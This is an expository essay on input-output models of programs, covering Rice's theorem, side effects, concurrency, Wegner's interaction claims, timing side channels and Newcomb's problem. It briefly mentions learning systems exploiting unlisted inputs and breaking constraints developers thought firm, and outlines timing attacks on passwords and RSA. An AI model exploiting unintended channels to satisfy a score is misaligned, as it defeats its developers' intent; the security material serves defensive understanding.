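# Input-output models of programs: what they leave out and when they fail

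## Programs, functions and the question to ask of a model

An input-output model of a program pairs each input with its output and leaves out everything else about the program. Computer scientists use such models to say what programs mean and to prove that they work. Decision theorists use them to describe agents and the predictors that try to foresee their actions. Philosophers of mind have long disputed whether a mind could be anything more than such a mapping. The model is a simplification in all of these uses, because two programs can return the same outputs for the same inputs but compute them very differently, and whether that difference matters depends on what someone wants to know.

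### One function, many programs

In mathematics, a function is a set of pairs. The squaring function contains the pairs (2, 4), (3, 9), (4, 16) and so on, one for each permitted input. It contains only these pairs, not a method of multiplying or the time multiplication takes. A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow. When the machine runs the program on an input, it either halts and returns an output or runs forever. The program's input-output function is the set of input-output pairs for which it halts. If the program fails to halt on some inputs, the function has no value for those inputs and is called a partial function. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, count two partial functions as equal when, for every input, either both have the same value or neither has a value.

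Three different programs can add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The first sets a total to zero, then uses a loop to add 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n. The second computes n(n+1)/2. The third is a lookup table, which stores the output for every possible input and retrieves the one it needs. For n = 1,000, all three return 500,500.

| Program | Work for n = 1,000 | What it keeps in memory |
|---|---|---|
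| Loop | 1,000 additions to the total | a counter and a running total |
| Formula | one addition, one multiplication, one halving | one intermediate number, 1,001,000 |
| Lookup table | one retrieval | 1,000 sums, one for each input from 1 to 1,000 |

The three programs compute the same function only over a limited range of inputs, here 1 to 1,000, because a lookup table for every whole number would be infinitely long. On input 1,001, the loop and the formula return 501,501, but the table has no entry.

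The loop and the formula compute the same function in exact arithmetic but can compute different functions on a real machine, so a claim that two programs compute the same function needs its own support. Suppose the machine stores whole numbers in 32 binary digits, which limits it to values below 4,294,967,296, and drops any digits that do not fit. On input 65,536, the loop correctly returns 2,147,516,416. The formula first multiplies 65,536 by 65,537, and the product exceeds 4,294,967,296 by 65,536. The machine keeps only that excess, halves it, and returns 32,768.

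Every computable function has infinitely many programs that compute it. Adding a useless instruction to a program, such as "add zero to the total", gives a different program that computes the same function, and this can be repeated indefinitely.

### Properties of the function and properties of the program

An extensional property of a program is one that it shares with every program that computes the same input-output function. An intensional property can differ between such programs. Dantsin and Wolpert give examples from recurrent neural networks, which take in a sequence of inputs and return a sequence of outputs. A network's running time is intensional because it belongs to the algorithm. Its robustness against small changes of input is extensional because if such changes make only small changes to one network's output, the same holds for every network with that function. For the sums,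 "returns an even number on input 3" is extensional, because every program that computes 1 + 2 + 3 correctly returns 6. "Performs fewer than ten additions on input 1,000" is intensional, because it is true of the formula and the table but false of the loop.

The formal definition needs a numbering of all programs. Write φ with the subscript m for the function that program number m computes, and treat a property P as the set of the numbers of the programs that have it. Then P is extensional if, for all m and n,

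φₘ = φₙ ⟹ (m ∈ P ⟺ n ∈ P).

So if two programs compute the same function, either both have the property or neither does. *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) starts from the function and treats the different programs that encode it as intensional descriptions of one extensional object. A yes-or-no predicate on programs then corresponds to a property of functions only if it gives the same answer for any two programs that encode the same function.

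The best-known result about extensional properties is Rice's theorem, which states that every nontrivial extensional property of programs is undecidable. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and some lack it, and undecidable if no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) leads up to the theorem with a very simple example, the function that adds 1 to its input. Infinitely many programs compute this function, and no algorithm can accept all of them and reject every other program.

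No algorithm can always tell whether a program computes the sum from 1 to n. Suppose a checker could. Take any program A and any input i, and write a program T that, given n, runs A on i, ignores the result, and then returns n(n+1)/2. If A halts on i, T computes the sum. If A runs forever on i, T never returns anything. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether A halts on i without running T. But no algorithm can decide this for every program and input (the halting problem), so the checker cannot exist.

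Comparing two programs is harder still. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) rules out even a procedure that can confirm two programs are equivalent whenever they are but may run forever when they are not, because no algorithm can list all the programs that compute a given function.

These results concern all programs at once. Dantsin and Wolpert prove a version of Rice's theorem for an idealised recurrent network with unlimited memory and exact fractions. They point out that such a result still allows for algorithms that test restricted classes of networks, just as it allows for verified software. If the three sum programs are known to halt and their inputs are limited to 1 to 1,000, anyone can compare them by running each one a thousand times. Rice's theorem also does not apply to properties of the steps a machine takes. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's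 Theorem* notes that it is decidable whether a machine runs for at least seven steps on input 1776. One can simply run it for seven steps and see. An intensional property can therefore be trivial to check even when no general method can decide an extensional one.

### Why the function model is so useful

A semantics for a programming language assigns a mathematical object to each program text. In the simplest case the object is the input-output function, so whether two programs mean the same thing depends on whether two functions are equal, a question mathematicians know how to handle. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, rely on the same idea. An optimising compiler may replace the loop above with the formula, provided it respects the limits of the machine's arithmetic, and the only difference the user notices is that the program runs faster.

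Functional programming is a style built around calls that behave like mathematical functions. Its central notion is the side effect, which is anything a call does besides returning a value, such as changing a variable that other parts of the program use, writing to a disk or printing on a screen. The blog post *functional architecture a definition* (2018) requires a pure function to always return the same output for the same input and to have no side effects. When a function meets both conditions, a call and its value are interchangeable, so a reader can replace a call to a function named findBestNumber with its result without knowing how the function works.

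Another post, *how side effects work in fp* (2022), shows how swapping a stored result for repeated calls can change what a program does. One piece of code calls foo() once, stores the result as x and uses x twice. A second piece calls foo() twice instead. If foo() only returns a value, and always the same one, the two pieces are equivalent. If it also prints a line, the first piece prints one line and the second prints two. Describing foo() as a set of input-output pairs leaves out the printing.

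This is a real drawback of the style, and programmers have argued over how to deal with it. The abstract of the dissertation *Functional Programming and Input/Output* gives ease of proof as the common attraction of functional programming, and the difficulty of expressing input and output while keeping programs verifiable as the common disappointment. According to the article *side effect* in nLab, a collaborative encyclopedia of mathematics, a language with side effects usually has no semantics in terms of plain sets and functions, and needs more complex mathematical structures.

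One repair is to give the function more inputs and outputs. *A Problem With I/O* takes the call that prints "Hello, World!", which appears to take a string and return nothing, and redescribes it as a function that takes a string and a world and returns a new world. The essay complains that this device has fooled programmers into thinking that input and output really are pure. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, recommends using only pure functions and declaring every effect in the program's types. Both approaches keep the function model by changing the interface, which is the choice of what counts as a program's input and output. Interaction and timing also complicate that choice.

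### The substitution test

A program's input-output function determines the answer to a question about the program only if the answer is the same for every program with that function. Such a question is about an extensional property. If replacing the program with another that has the same function could change the answer, the function alone is not enough to determine it.

The question "What does the program return for 1,000?" passes. "Does it fit into a kilobyte of memory?" fails, because the loop and the formula fit easily, while a table of 1,000 sums at four bytes each takes about four kilobytes. One such pair of programs is enough to show that a question fails. Showing that a question passes requires an argument about all the programs with the function, including wasteful and bizarre ones that nobody would write, so it isn't enough that no counterexample has come to mind.

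In practice people seldom start from the function alone. An engineer who knows that the program is either the loop or the formula can answer the kilobyte question without looking further, but that answer depends on knowing something about the code. An engineer who forgets this will give the wrong answer if a colleague replaces the code with the table.

A question can pass the test and still be hard to answer, because the test only shows which facts the answer depends on. "Does the program ever return zero?" passes, since the function determines the answer, but by Rice's theorem no algorithm answers it for every program.

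The failures so far have been about speed and memory, which no programmer would expect a set of input-output pairs to record. The answer is less obvious when the question is about the consequences of running a program, especially one built to predict a person's behavior.

### Newcomb's problem and the claim about side effects

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the second. A predictor, usually called Omega, predicts the agent's choice with high accuracy and has put the million in the second box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

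| | Omega predicted "only the second" | Omega predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, and the money is already in place. But if Omega is right with probability p whatever the agent does, agents who take only the second box receive p × $1,000,000 on average, and those who take both receive $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. The first average is larger when p exceeds 0.5005. Decision theorists disagree about which comparison should guide the choice.

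In *Functional Side Effects*, a post of 14 January 2014 on the forum LessWrong, Scott Garrabrant argued that Omega, the predictor in Newcomb's problem, is a function with a side effect. Omega looks like a single call in a functional language that takes facts about the agent and the universe and returns either 1,000,000 or 0. The side effect is that the agent takes only one box. If Omega had returned 1,000,000 without simulating the agent (running a model of the agent step by step), and the agent had known this, the agent would have taken both boxes.

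As it stands, this comparison does not meet the substitution test, because the two versions of Omega compute different functions even though they return the same number on this occasion. A program that always returns 1,000,000 fills the box for people who take both boxes, while the predictor leaves it empty for them. In *Functional Side Effects*, Garrabrant anticipates the objection that all that matters is the mathematical function, including its values in cases that never arise. He grants that this is reasonable for Newcomb's problem but denies that it carries over to other cases, mainly a pair of predictors that treat the person inside the simulation differently.

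Some commenters rejected the post's vocabulary. In functional programming, a side effect is a change that a call makes to the state of the program around it. Neither an agent's reasoning about Omega's code nor the welfare of a simulated person is a change of that kind. Garrabrant conceded that what he had in mind does not fit this definition and said he regretted the language, but he still thought the analogy worth drawing. He also said that he was trying to stimulate discussion and had no coherent solution to offer. The effects he had in mind are better described as consequences of a program's mechanism, the steps and internal states by which it gets from input to output.

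Garrabrant's claim that "Sometimes the input-output model of computation is an over simplification" does not depend on the disputed word. Running time alone would make the claim true, but he sets running time aside in the post's first paragraph. The claim is then worth arguing about only if there are two programs that have the same input-output function but differ in something other than speed, and someone has a reason to care which one runs.

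## Deciding what counts as input and output

Applying the substitution test requires first fixing the interface, which is what counts as an input and what counts as an output. The interface determines whether two programs have the same input-output function, so a property can be intensional under one interface and extensional under another. For example, if the output of the summing programs is only the sum, the loop and the formula compute the same function at different speeds. If the output is the pair (sum, running time), they compute different functions, and running time is extensional because any program with the same function as the loop must take just as long to run.

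The list of inputs is incomplete if a program returns different outputs for the same declared input. The list of outputs is incomplete if two programs return the same values but one also prints a line, or takes longer in a way that someone can measure and use. A bad choice of interface is harder to notice when two programs match in every test run in isolation and differ only when run beside other programs.

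### Programs that share a variable

Suppose one program is the single instruction x := 2, which stores 2 in the variable x, and another is x := 1 followed by x := x + 1. Run alone, each leaves x at 2, whatever value x had before. If a program's meaning is a function from the contents of memory at the start to the contents at the end, the two programs have the same meaning, and a compiler that used this definition could replace the longer one with the shorter.

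Another process that also sets x to 2 might run at the same time. If each instruction runs without interruption, the instructions of the longer program and the other process can run in three different orders.

| Order of the steps | Final value of x |
|---|---|
| other process sets x := 2; then x := 1; then x := x + 1 | 2 |
| x := 1; then other process sets x := 2; then x := x + 1 | 3 |
| x := 1; then x := x + 1; then other process sets x := 2 | 2 |

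With the one-instruction program in its place, x always ends at 2. So the replacement changes what the whole system can do, even though the two programs compute the same function on their own. Listing each program's possible final values doesn't help either, because each program on its own can only end with 2.

The shared variable is an input in the middle of the run, but the interface only has inputs at the start. As *Programming Concurrent Systems* (2023) explains, processes normally run at unknown and varying speeds, so after one process acts, any process might act next. To remove this uncertainty entirely, programmers must dictate which process goes next, and then a slow process can hold up a fast one.

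A finer interface distinguishes the two programs by counting each read of x as an input and each write as an output. The short program writes 2, while the long one writes 1, reads some value v and writes v + 1. When the long program runs alone, v is always 1, but when it runs beside the other process, v can be 2. This interface is still a simplification, because it hides how the machine adds 1 to v. *Pi Calculus Tutorial*, an introduction to a formal language for communicating processes, casts doubt on such repairs, arguing that concurrent agents do not fit the function mould "without severe distortion".

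### Wegner's argument about interaction

Wegner (1996), in *The Paradigm Shift from Algorithms to Interaction*, published in 1997 as *Why Interaction Is More Powerful Than Algorithms*, went much further, concluding that interactive systems can do things no algorithm can. In programming, an object is a unit that holds its own data and provides operations on them. Wegner compared an algorithm to a sales contract, which exchanges one input for one output, and an object to a marriage contract, which covers everything that may happen over a lifetime. For example, the result of checking a bank account's balance depends not only on the checking operation but also on deposits and withdrawals that cannot be predicted or controlled from within the account.

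A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, starts with its whole input on a tape and accepts nothing more while it computes. Wegner defined an interaction machine as a Turing machine that can also receive input and produce output while it computes, and claimed that its behaviour does not reduce to that of a Turing machine. He argued that no finite tape can hold this machine's input, because an adversary can always add another item. He concluded that Church's thesis, which holds that Turing machines can compute everything that is intuitively computable, fails once computing includes interaction. He cited Robin Milner as a forerunner for noticing as early as 1975 that sequential algorithms cannot express concurrent processes.

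In Wegner's most vivid example, a machine that only repeats its input plays two chess masters at once by copying each master's moves onto the other's board. It can expect to win half the games without knowing any chess. But this is weak evidence for extra computing power, because the machine computes a very simple function, "return the latest input", and the masters choose all the moves.

Prasse and Rittgen replied in *Why Church's thesis still holds* (1998) that Wegner's definition of computability differs markedly from the classical one, and that the thesis survives his criticism. The classical thesis is about which functions a mechanical procedure can compute, and letting some of the input arrive late doesn't add any functions to that class.

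*Feedback on Wegner Paper*, a University of Edinburgh marker's notes on students' criticisms of the article, points out that Wegner neither formally defined an interactive system nor proved that such systems exceed algorithms. It adds that computer scientists had formal ways to describe input that arrives during a computation, such as lazy lists, which produce their next element only on demand and could fetch it from the environment. The marker's best objection is that the supposed extra power of interaction comes from leaving part of the system out of the model. A model of two interacting agents is a concurrent system, for which Wegner accepted that an algorithmic description exists. Modelling only one of them and assigning the other to the environment gives an interaction machine, although the agents themselves are the same.

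Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation?*, described recording every keystroke that someone types into a computer during its working life, then feeding the recording to a second, identical computer with the same starting program. The second computer goes through the same states and produces the same outputs, although its whole input was on tape before it started. They also showed that an ordinary Turing machine can keep its memory between conversations if every instruction to halt is replaced with one to return to the starting state and read more input.

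The recording exists only after the conversation, however, and someone at the keyboard may choose the next keystroke in response to the last output. A model that covers conversations that never took place needs a function on histories. For a deterministic program, let i₁, …, iₙ be the inputs so far and let F give the next output:

F(i₁, …, iₙ) = oₙ.

For the bank account, F(deposit 100, check) = 100 and F(deposit 100, withdraw 30, check) = 70. Checking the balance can give different results, but the history determines which one. This requires no infinite tape, because each output depends only on a finite history. Wegner also argued, correctly, that nobody can enumerate all the infinite sequences of input, but a program that doubles each number it receives can handle every one of them with a single instruction.

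Interaction therefore doesn't change what is computable, and most of Wegner's examples are functions once the history counts as input. The remaining differences concern convenience and where information comes from. Aaronson, in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, compared Wegner's complaint to objecting that Turing machines cannot toast bread, since a Turing machine connected to a toaster can run the toaster's logic. Vijay D'Silva, commenting on that post, agreed that Turing machines can simulate every interactive formalism, but called them inconvenient for research on interaction because the encodings obscure the interesting issues. *We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope* takes a similar middle position, that formalisms which agree on what is computable can still differ in expressive power. Cockshott and Michaelson also granted a practical difference. A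 computer with a blank disk and a startup program of 2¹⁹ bits, or 64 kilobytes, can never produce more than about that much information by itself, however long it runs, but it can produce more if it receives input from a keyboard.

Wegner continued to defend the claim. Goldin and Wegner (2008), in *The Interactive Nature of Computing*, argued against what they called the strong Church-Turing thesis. Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin, in *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines*, offered a new proof that interaction machines are more powerful than Turing machines. Their proof extends the definition of an interaction machine to include multiple interactive components, so it does not settle the dispute over the original claim.

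Histories are not enough when programs make random choices. Suppose program P either prints 0 and stops, or waits for an input and then prints 0 and 1. Program Q can do either of these, or it can print 0, wait for an input and then print 1. Without an input, each program prints either 0 or nothing. With an input, each prints either 0 alone or 0 and 1, so a table that pairs input histories with possible output histories is the same for both. Suppose each program's output is then connected to its own input. Q can print 0, receive that 0 as its input and print 1. P can never print 1, because its only option that prints 1 starts by waiting for an input that never comes. To distinguish P from Q, the history must show whether the first 0 came before or after the input.

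### Running time as an output

Recording the order of events still doesn't capture their timing. Wegner gives the example of an account that earns interest, where each operation needs a time stamp because the balance depends on when the operation happened. Time is an input in this example, but it can also be an output, and it may then reveal information that the programmer meant to hide.

A program might compare a guess with a stored password of eight lower-case letters and return only yes or no. Trying all 26⁸ possible passwords, about 2.1 × 10¹¹, at a thousand guesses a second would take more than six years. But if the program compares letter by letter and stops at the first wrong one, a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer than one with the wrong first letter. An attacker who can measure the difference tries each of the 26 letters in first place, keeps the slowest, and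 moves on to the second place. For the last letter, the attacker tries each letter until the program returns yes. The attack needs at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses, which take about a fifth of a second at the same rate. Real measurements are noisy, but even repeating each guess a thousand times would take less than four minutes.

A program that always compares all eight letters has the same input-output function but gives this attacker no timing differences to measure. The question "How many guesses does an attacker need?" therefore fails the substitution test if the output is only yes or no. Security engineers call running time a side channel here, meaning a way for information to leave a program other than through its declared output.

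Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996) showed that a program's running time can reveal an entire cryptographic key. Several cryptographic systems compute the remainder when yˣ is divided by n, where y is a message the attacker can see and x is the secret key. A simple program for this goes through the binary digits of x in turn and does an extra multiplication for each 1. The time a multiplication takes depends slightly on the numbers being multiplied. An attacker who already knows the first few digits can repeat the calculation up to that point and work out which messages would make an extra multiplication for the next digit slow. If the total running time is longer for those messages, the program probably did that multiplication, so the next digit is probably 1. The attacker can then use the same measurements to find the digit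 after that.

Kocher tested the statistics on RSAREF, a cryptographic toolkit, running on a 120 MHz Pentium. With 250 timings per comparison, the correct guess fitted the measurements better than an incorrect one in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or 88.5%. This accuracy is enough to recover a key because later predictions stop matching the measured times after a wrong guess, so the attacker can go back and correct it.

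Random delays are a poor defence, since an attacker can average them out with more measurements. Kocher preferred blinding, which multiplies the message by a secret random number before the calculation and corrects the result afterwards. The program still computes its declared function, but by a different mechanism, so the attacker no longer knows which numbers it is multiplying. Kocher noted that blinding does not provably rule out every timing attack.

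Another defence is constant-time programming, which aims to keep secrets from affecting the running time at all. If T(s, g) is the time the password check takes with stored password s and guess g, the requirement is

T(s, g) = T(s′, g) for all s, s′ and g.

This property is intensional if the interface returns only yes or no, but extensional if the output also includes the running time. Ordinary compilers work with the narrower interface, so they may undo the programmer's precautions while still computing the right function. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) examined how often this happens in eight widely used cryptographic libraries. They compiled the libraries for six processor architectures with many compiler versions and settings, giving 44,604 test cases. In each case they ran the compiled program with different secret keys, held everything else fixed, and looked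 for differences in the order of instructions or the memory addresses used.

Schneider and colleagues found such differences even in code that had been formally verified to be free of side channels. A programmer may avoid an if-statement that depends on a secret by computing the choice with bitwise arithmetic, but some compilers recognise the arithmetic and turn it back into a branch. The researchers did not examine how many of these leaks an attacker could exploit. They note that some may be harmless, and that their method can find leaks but cannot prove that there are none.

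According to *FreeSBee* (2026), some specialised compilers provably preserve the constant-time property during translation. Such a compiler still replaces one program with another, but the interface it must preserve includes what an attacker can observe. Schneider and colleagues report that people rarely use specialised compilers for security-critical libraries, partly because these compilers support few processors.

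### Inputs that nobody listed

Leaving running time out of a model is a choice, since programmers have always known about it. But a model can also leave out an input that nobody has thought of, as happened in an experiment from the early 2000s. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio* describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. Each circuit consisted of ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. An evolutionary algorithm chose the switch settings, tested each circuit on the physical board and bred new settings from those that scored best. The target was 25,000 cycles per second, without the capacitors that normally set the timing.

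Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably when Layzell connected an oscilloscope. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough to pass for oscillation during each two-millisecond test. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Layzell had made the score reward a strong output even if it was only noise, which favoured amplifiers, because evolution did not get started otherwise.

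According to their declared interface, these circuits had no input and produced a signal as output. With the computers switched off, the same switch settings would have produced something else. Testing the output in that laboratory could not have revealed this unless someone varied the surroundings, and nobody had a reason to vary the radio waves. Other circuits had stranger dependencies, such as oscillators that stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope as a path to ground and failed without it. Replacing the transistors in an oscillator with nominally identical ones could change its frequency by as much as 30%.

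Bird and Layzell conclude that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio. The person who writes a simulation decides in advance which features of the environment can affect the circuit, and so fixes the interface. A physical circuit can also respond to features that its designer never considered. Designing by trial and error and keeping whatever scores well risks selecting designs that depend on such features. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, including cases in which systems broke constraints that their developers had thought firm.

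### Adding the effect to the output

Each repair so far takes something that matters but that the input-output function leaves out, and makes it an input or an output. Readings of a variable, whole histories, running times and radio waves can all be added this way. One commenter on *Functional Side Effects* extended this to simulated people, saying that simulating someone is itself an output.

The recipe has its uses. *A Problem With I/O* points out that in many programming languages, a "function" that is supposed to return a whole number might also launch missiles. If the declared output includes the launch, a reader can see that a call does more than calculate. Some languages do this systematically. Aalto University's *Introduction to Functional Programming* explains that a program in such a language can produce a description of input and output actions, which happen only when the system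 executes the description. The description is an ordinary value, so the programmer can store it, combine it with others or discard it before anything happens.

A list of inputs and outputs is uninformative if it has no limit. A programmer could extend the previous section's device by making every function take the world as input and return it as output. *Accidentally Introducing Side Effects into Purely Functional Code*, from Programming in the Twenty-First Century, calls this case intentionally pathological. Every program would then count as a function, but a reader who sees that a function takes and returns a world learns nothing about what it uses or changes.

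An output that records every step has a similar defect. If the summing loop's output for n = 1,000 has to include every running total, the loop returns a thousand numbers, starting 1, 3, 6, 10, while the formula returns 1,001,000 and then 500,500. The two programs now have different functions, and only a program that computes the same totals can replace the loop. Questions about those totals now pass the substitution test, but only because no interesting substitutions are left. An abstraction is useful because it treats different programs as the same for some purpose, whereas a complete record of the steps describes the mechanism in the form of an input-output function.

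Even a complete record of a program's steps depends on what counts as a step. Two runs can follow the same steps in the source code but different steps in the machine code, as happened in the cryptographic libraries. A list of machine instructions also leaves out the radio waves the computer emits while running them.

A better choice of inputs and outputs would therefore usually repair a failed model, but often people can identify that choice only in hindsight. They need to know which part of the mechanism or the surroundings mattered, and the model was supposed to make it unnecessary to look at those. The repair works best when someone can name the effect in advance and include only as much detail about it as is useful. For the password check, the total running time is enough, and a log of every comparison is unnecessary. For the shared variable, the interface needs the reads and writes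 but not the arithmetic between them. For the evolved circuit, nobody could have listed every effect that mattered, so an engineer would have to shield the circuit or test it in many different rooms.

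## Checking whether the program is being predicted

A predictor is a program whose main input is another program, the agent it predicts. In Newcomb's problem, someone might replace either Omega (the predictor) or the agent with its input-output function. Garrabrant's Newcomb argument does not show that either replacement fails, but other cases do.

### One output, an accuracy rate and a whole function

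Garrabrant's *Functional Side Effects* compares two Omegas, one that predicts the agent and one that always returns 1,000,000. They compute different functions. Omega fills the box without having observed the agent's choice, so its input is a description of the agent before the choice. Two such inputs are enough to tell the programs apart.

| | Agent who will take only the second box | Agent who will take both boxes |
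|---|---|---|
| Predicting Omega returns | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent receives | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Constant Omega returns | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Agent receives | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Anyone who knows both functions can fill in the whole table without reading any code. The comparison shows that a single output is a poor model of Omega, but it is not evidence against using the input-output function.

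Garrabrant also foresaw the objection that the agent responds to beliefs about Omega and not to Omega's workings. A commenter developed this objection, arguing that the model can list the agent's information as an output if it comes from Omega, for instance as a notice on the box, and that otherwise the information is not an effect of running Omega. Garrabrant first agreed that the Newcomb case contains no side effect relative to the entire function. He then took this back because the agent's choice also depends on what Omega does in situations that never arise. But Omega's function already includes what it would return for other inputs.

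An accuracy rate also doesn't determine which function a predictor computes. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is right 80% of the time. It might sort people by church membership, library loans or bowling scores, and predict that each person will do what most people in the same category do. Another predictor might simulate each person's thoughts but make enough mistakes to be right only 80% of the time. If one townsperson reached a different conclusion while thinking about the boxes, and nothing else changed, the category predictor would return the same answer because the person's category would be the same. The simulation would often return a different answer, so the two predictors compute different functions despite having the same accuracy.

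Whether this matters depends on the decision theory. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by what it indicates about the outcome, so they need only the accuracy rate, and at 80% they take one box from either predictor. Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it causes. Neal defends their view and would take both boxes from the category predictor, because the choice doesn't influence the lists, even if the two have common causes.

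Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, favour taking one box from Omega, but they too distinguish predictors from mere correlations. They compare Omega with a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer, in an imaginary world where smoking itself is harmless. Giving up cigarettes does not remove the lesion, whereas a different way of deciding would have changed Omega's prediction, because Omega has a model of how the agent decides. By this standard, a predictor that consults only church lists looks more like the lesion.

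### Might the agent be the simulation?

Testing the function model requires two Omegas that give the same output for every agent but work differently. One might simulate the agent's deliberation in full detail, while the other reaches the same answers by different reasoning. A causal decision theorist might treat them differently, even though both pay the same amounts to the same agents.

In Neal's version of the argument, Omega scans a participant's brain, simulates their upcoming thinking at faster than normal speed, and fills the box according to the result. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of. Under this assumption, the simulation is conscious and has the same thoughts as the participant, so someone looking at the two boxes cannot tell whether they are the participant or the simulation.

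The choice has different effects in the two cases. A simulated decision to take one box causes Omega to put $1,000,000 in the real box. The same decision by the real participant gives up $1,000 and changes nothing else. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give each possibility a probability of 1/2. The causal advantage of taking one box is then

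0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

If the probability of being the simulation is q, the expected advantage of taking one box is q × $1,000,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000, which is positive whenever q exceeds 1/1,001. A causal theorist who accepts the argument should take one box even if being the simulation is quite unlikely.

This sum counts the real participant's money as a gain for the simulated chooser, who will never spend it. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) makes the assumption explicit, describing the real person and the simulation as separate entities that "share common interests". If the simulated chooser cares only about their own experiences, the first term of the sum disappears, and taking one box is $500 worse than taking both. Slight concern for the participant is enough to reverse this. At q = 1/2, taking one box is better whenever the simulated chooser values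 each of the participant's dollars at more than 0.001 of a dollar of their own.

The argument also covers less accurate predictors. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor with 75% accuracy as one that tosses a coin. After heads, it fills the box at random. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The agent's probability of being the simulation is controversial, because the case resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and must say how likely heads is. "Halfers" assign probability 1/2 to each side of the coin, which leaves 1/4 for being the simulation. "Thirders" give equal weight to the three situations the agent might be in, which gives 1/3. The advantage of taking one box is $249,250 on the halfers' figure and about $332,667 on the thirders', so the controversy does not affect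 the choice here.

Omega might also use one simulation to predict a million identical participants. Each chooser's probability of being the simulation is then about one in a million, far below 1/1,001. But the simulated choice now determines what goes in a million boxes. If the chooser cares equally about all the participants, the advantage of taking one box rises to almost $999,000.

Neal acknowledges that, on a strict reading, a simulating Omega could pose a different problem from Newcomb's. The usual description tells participants that Omega has already filled the box or left it empty, and someone who might be the simulation cannot be sure of that.

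A more common reply is that a predictor need not simulate anyone. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, quotes a version of Newcomb's problem in which a psychologist has been wrong only once per hundred predictions. He might base his predictions on a gene, a study of the person's childhood or their responses to Rorschach tests. Barnett also recounts David Lewis's point that the problem requires only some potentially predictive process, such as running a replica.

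Neal agrees that moderate accuracy does not require simulation, but thinks that accuracy of, say, 99.99% does. A choice might depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or whether a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation, and no list of categories can capture that. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* calls the prediction problem "you-complete", meaning that a reliable predictor would need a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of the person. These are arguments from plausibility, and they are strongest for people whose thoughts vary a lot. A short interview might be enough to predict a philosopher who has spent thirty years arguing for taking one box. If the agent is a ten-line program that always returns "one box", Omega can predict its output by reading the code.

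So two Omegas could compute the same function while only one of them contains a simulated person. Yudkowsky and Soares would take one box from both, since they allow the predictor's representation of the agent to be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. Evidential theorists would do the same because the two are equally accurate. On Neal's view, the right choice could depend on whether Omega's calculation is conscious, even if its outputs are the same either way. He considers the possibility that a detailed simulation has no experiences, making it what philosophers call a zombie. A conscious participant would then know that they were not the simulation, and Neal thinks they should treat the prediction like one based on categories and take both boxes.

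Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might avoid this dependence by treating anything that is certain to act exactly as it does as a copy of itself, however that thing works. They use a dependence function, which gives the predictor's probability of predicting "one box" for each probability with which the agent takes one box. From this function they derive the probability that the agent should assign to being the prediction. They prove that if the dependence function is differentiable, a causal theorist with these beliefs can always endorse the policy that would have been best to commit to in advance.

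The proof does not cover dependence functions that jump, as when Omega fills the box only for agents who are certain to take one box. Cooper and colleagues show that at least one problem with a jump defeats every theory of this kind that gives some probability to the agent being any exact copy that might exist, and none to the agent being in situations that cannot occur. Many causal theorists can therefore use the function in place of the mechanism, but only if they accept that they might "be" a prediction made without a simulation.

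### Fair problems

The substitution test applies to the agent too. If agents with the same input-output function always receive the same payoffs in a decision problem, the function is an adequate model of the agent for calculating those payoffs. Such problems are called fair. Yudkowsky and Soares informally define fair problems as ones in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem.

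An offer of $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y is fair. An offer that pays $10 only to an agent that chooses X because X comes first in the alphabet is unfair, since the payoff depends on the algorithm behind the choice. An agent that chooses X to get the money gives the same output as one that chooses alphabetically, but only the alphabetizing agent gets paid.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory (FDT), which tells an agent to choose as if fixing the output of the function it computes. They judge the theory by how much its followers earn, and they need the notion of fairness because no theory can earn the most in every problem. A mind reader could, for example, offer $1,000,000 only to evidential decision theorists. Causal theorists defend taking both boxes in a similar way, arguing that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, so the wealth of people who take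 one box doesn't show that they chose rationally. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Omega, the predictor, rewards the predicted choice, so an agent that predictably takes one box can collect the $1,000,000 whatever reasoning it uses.

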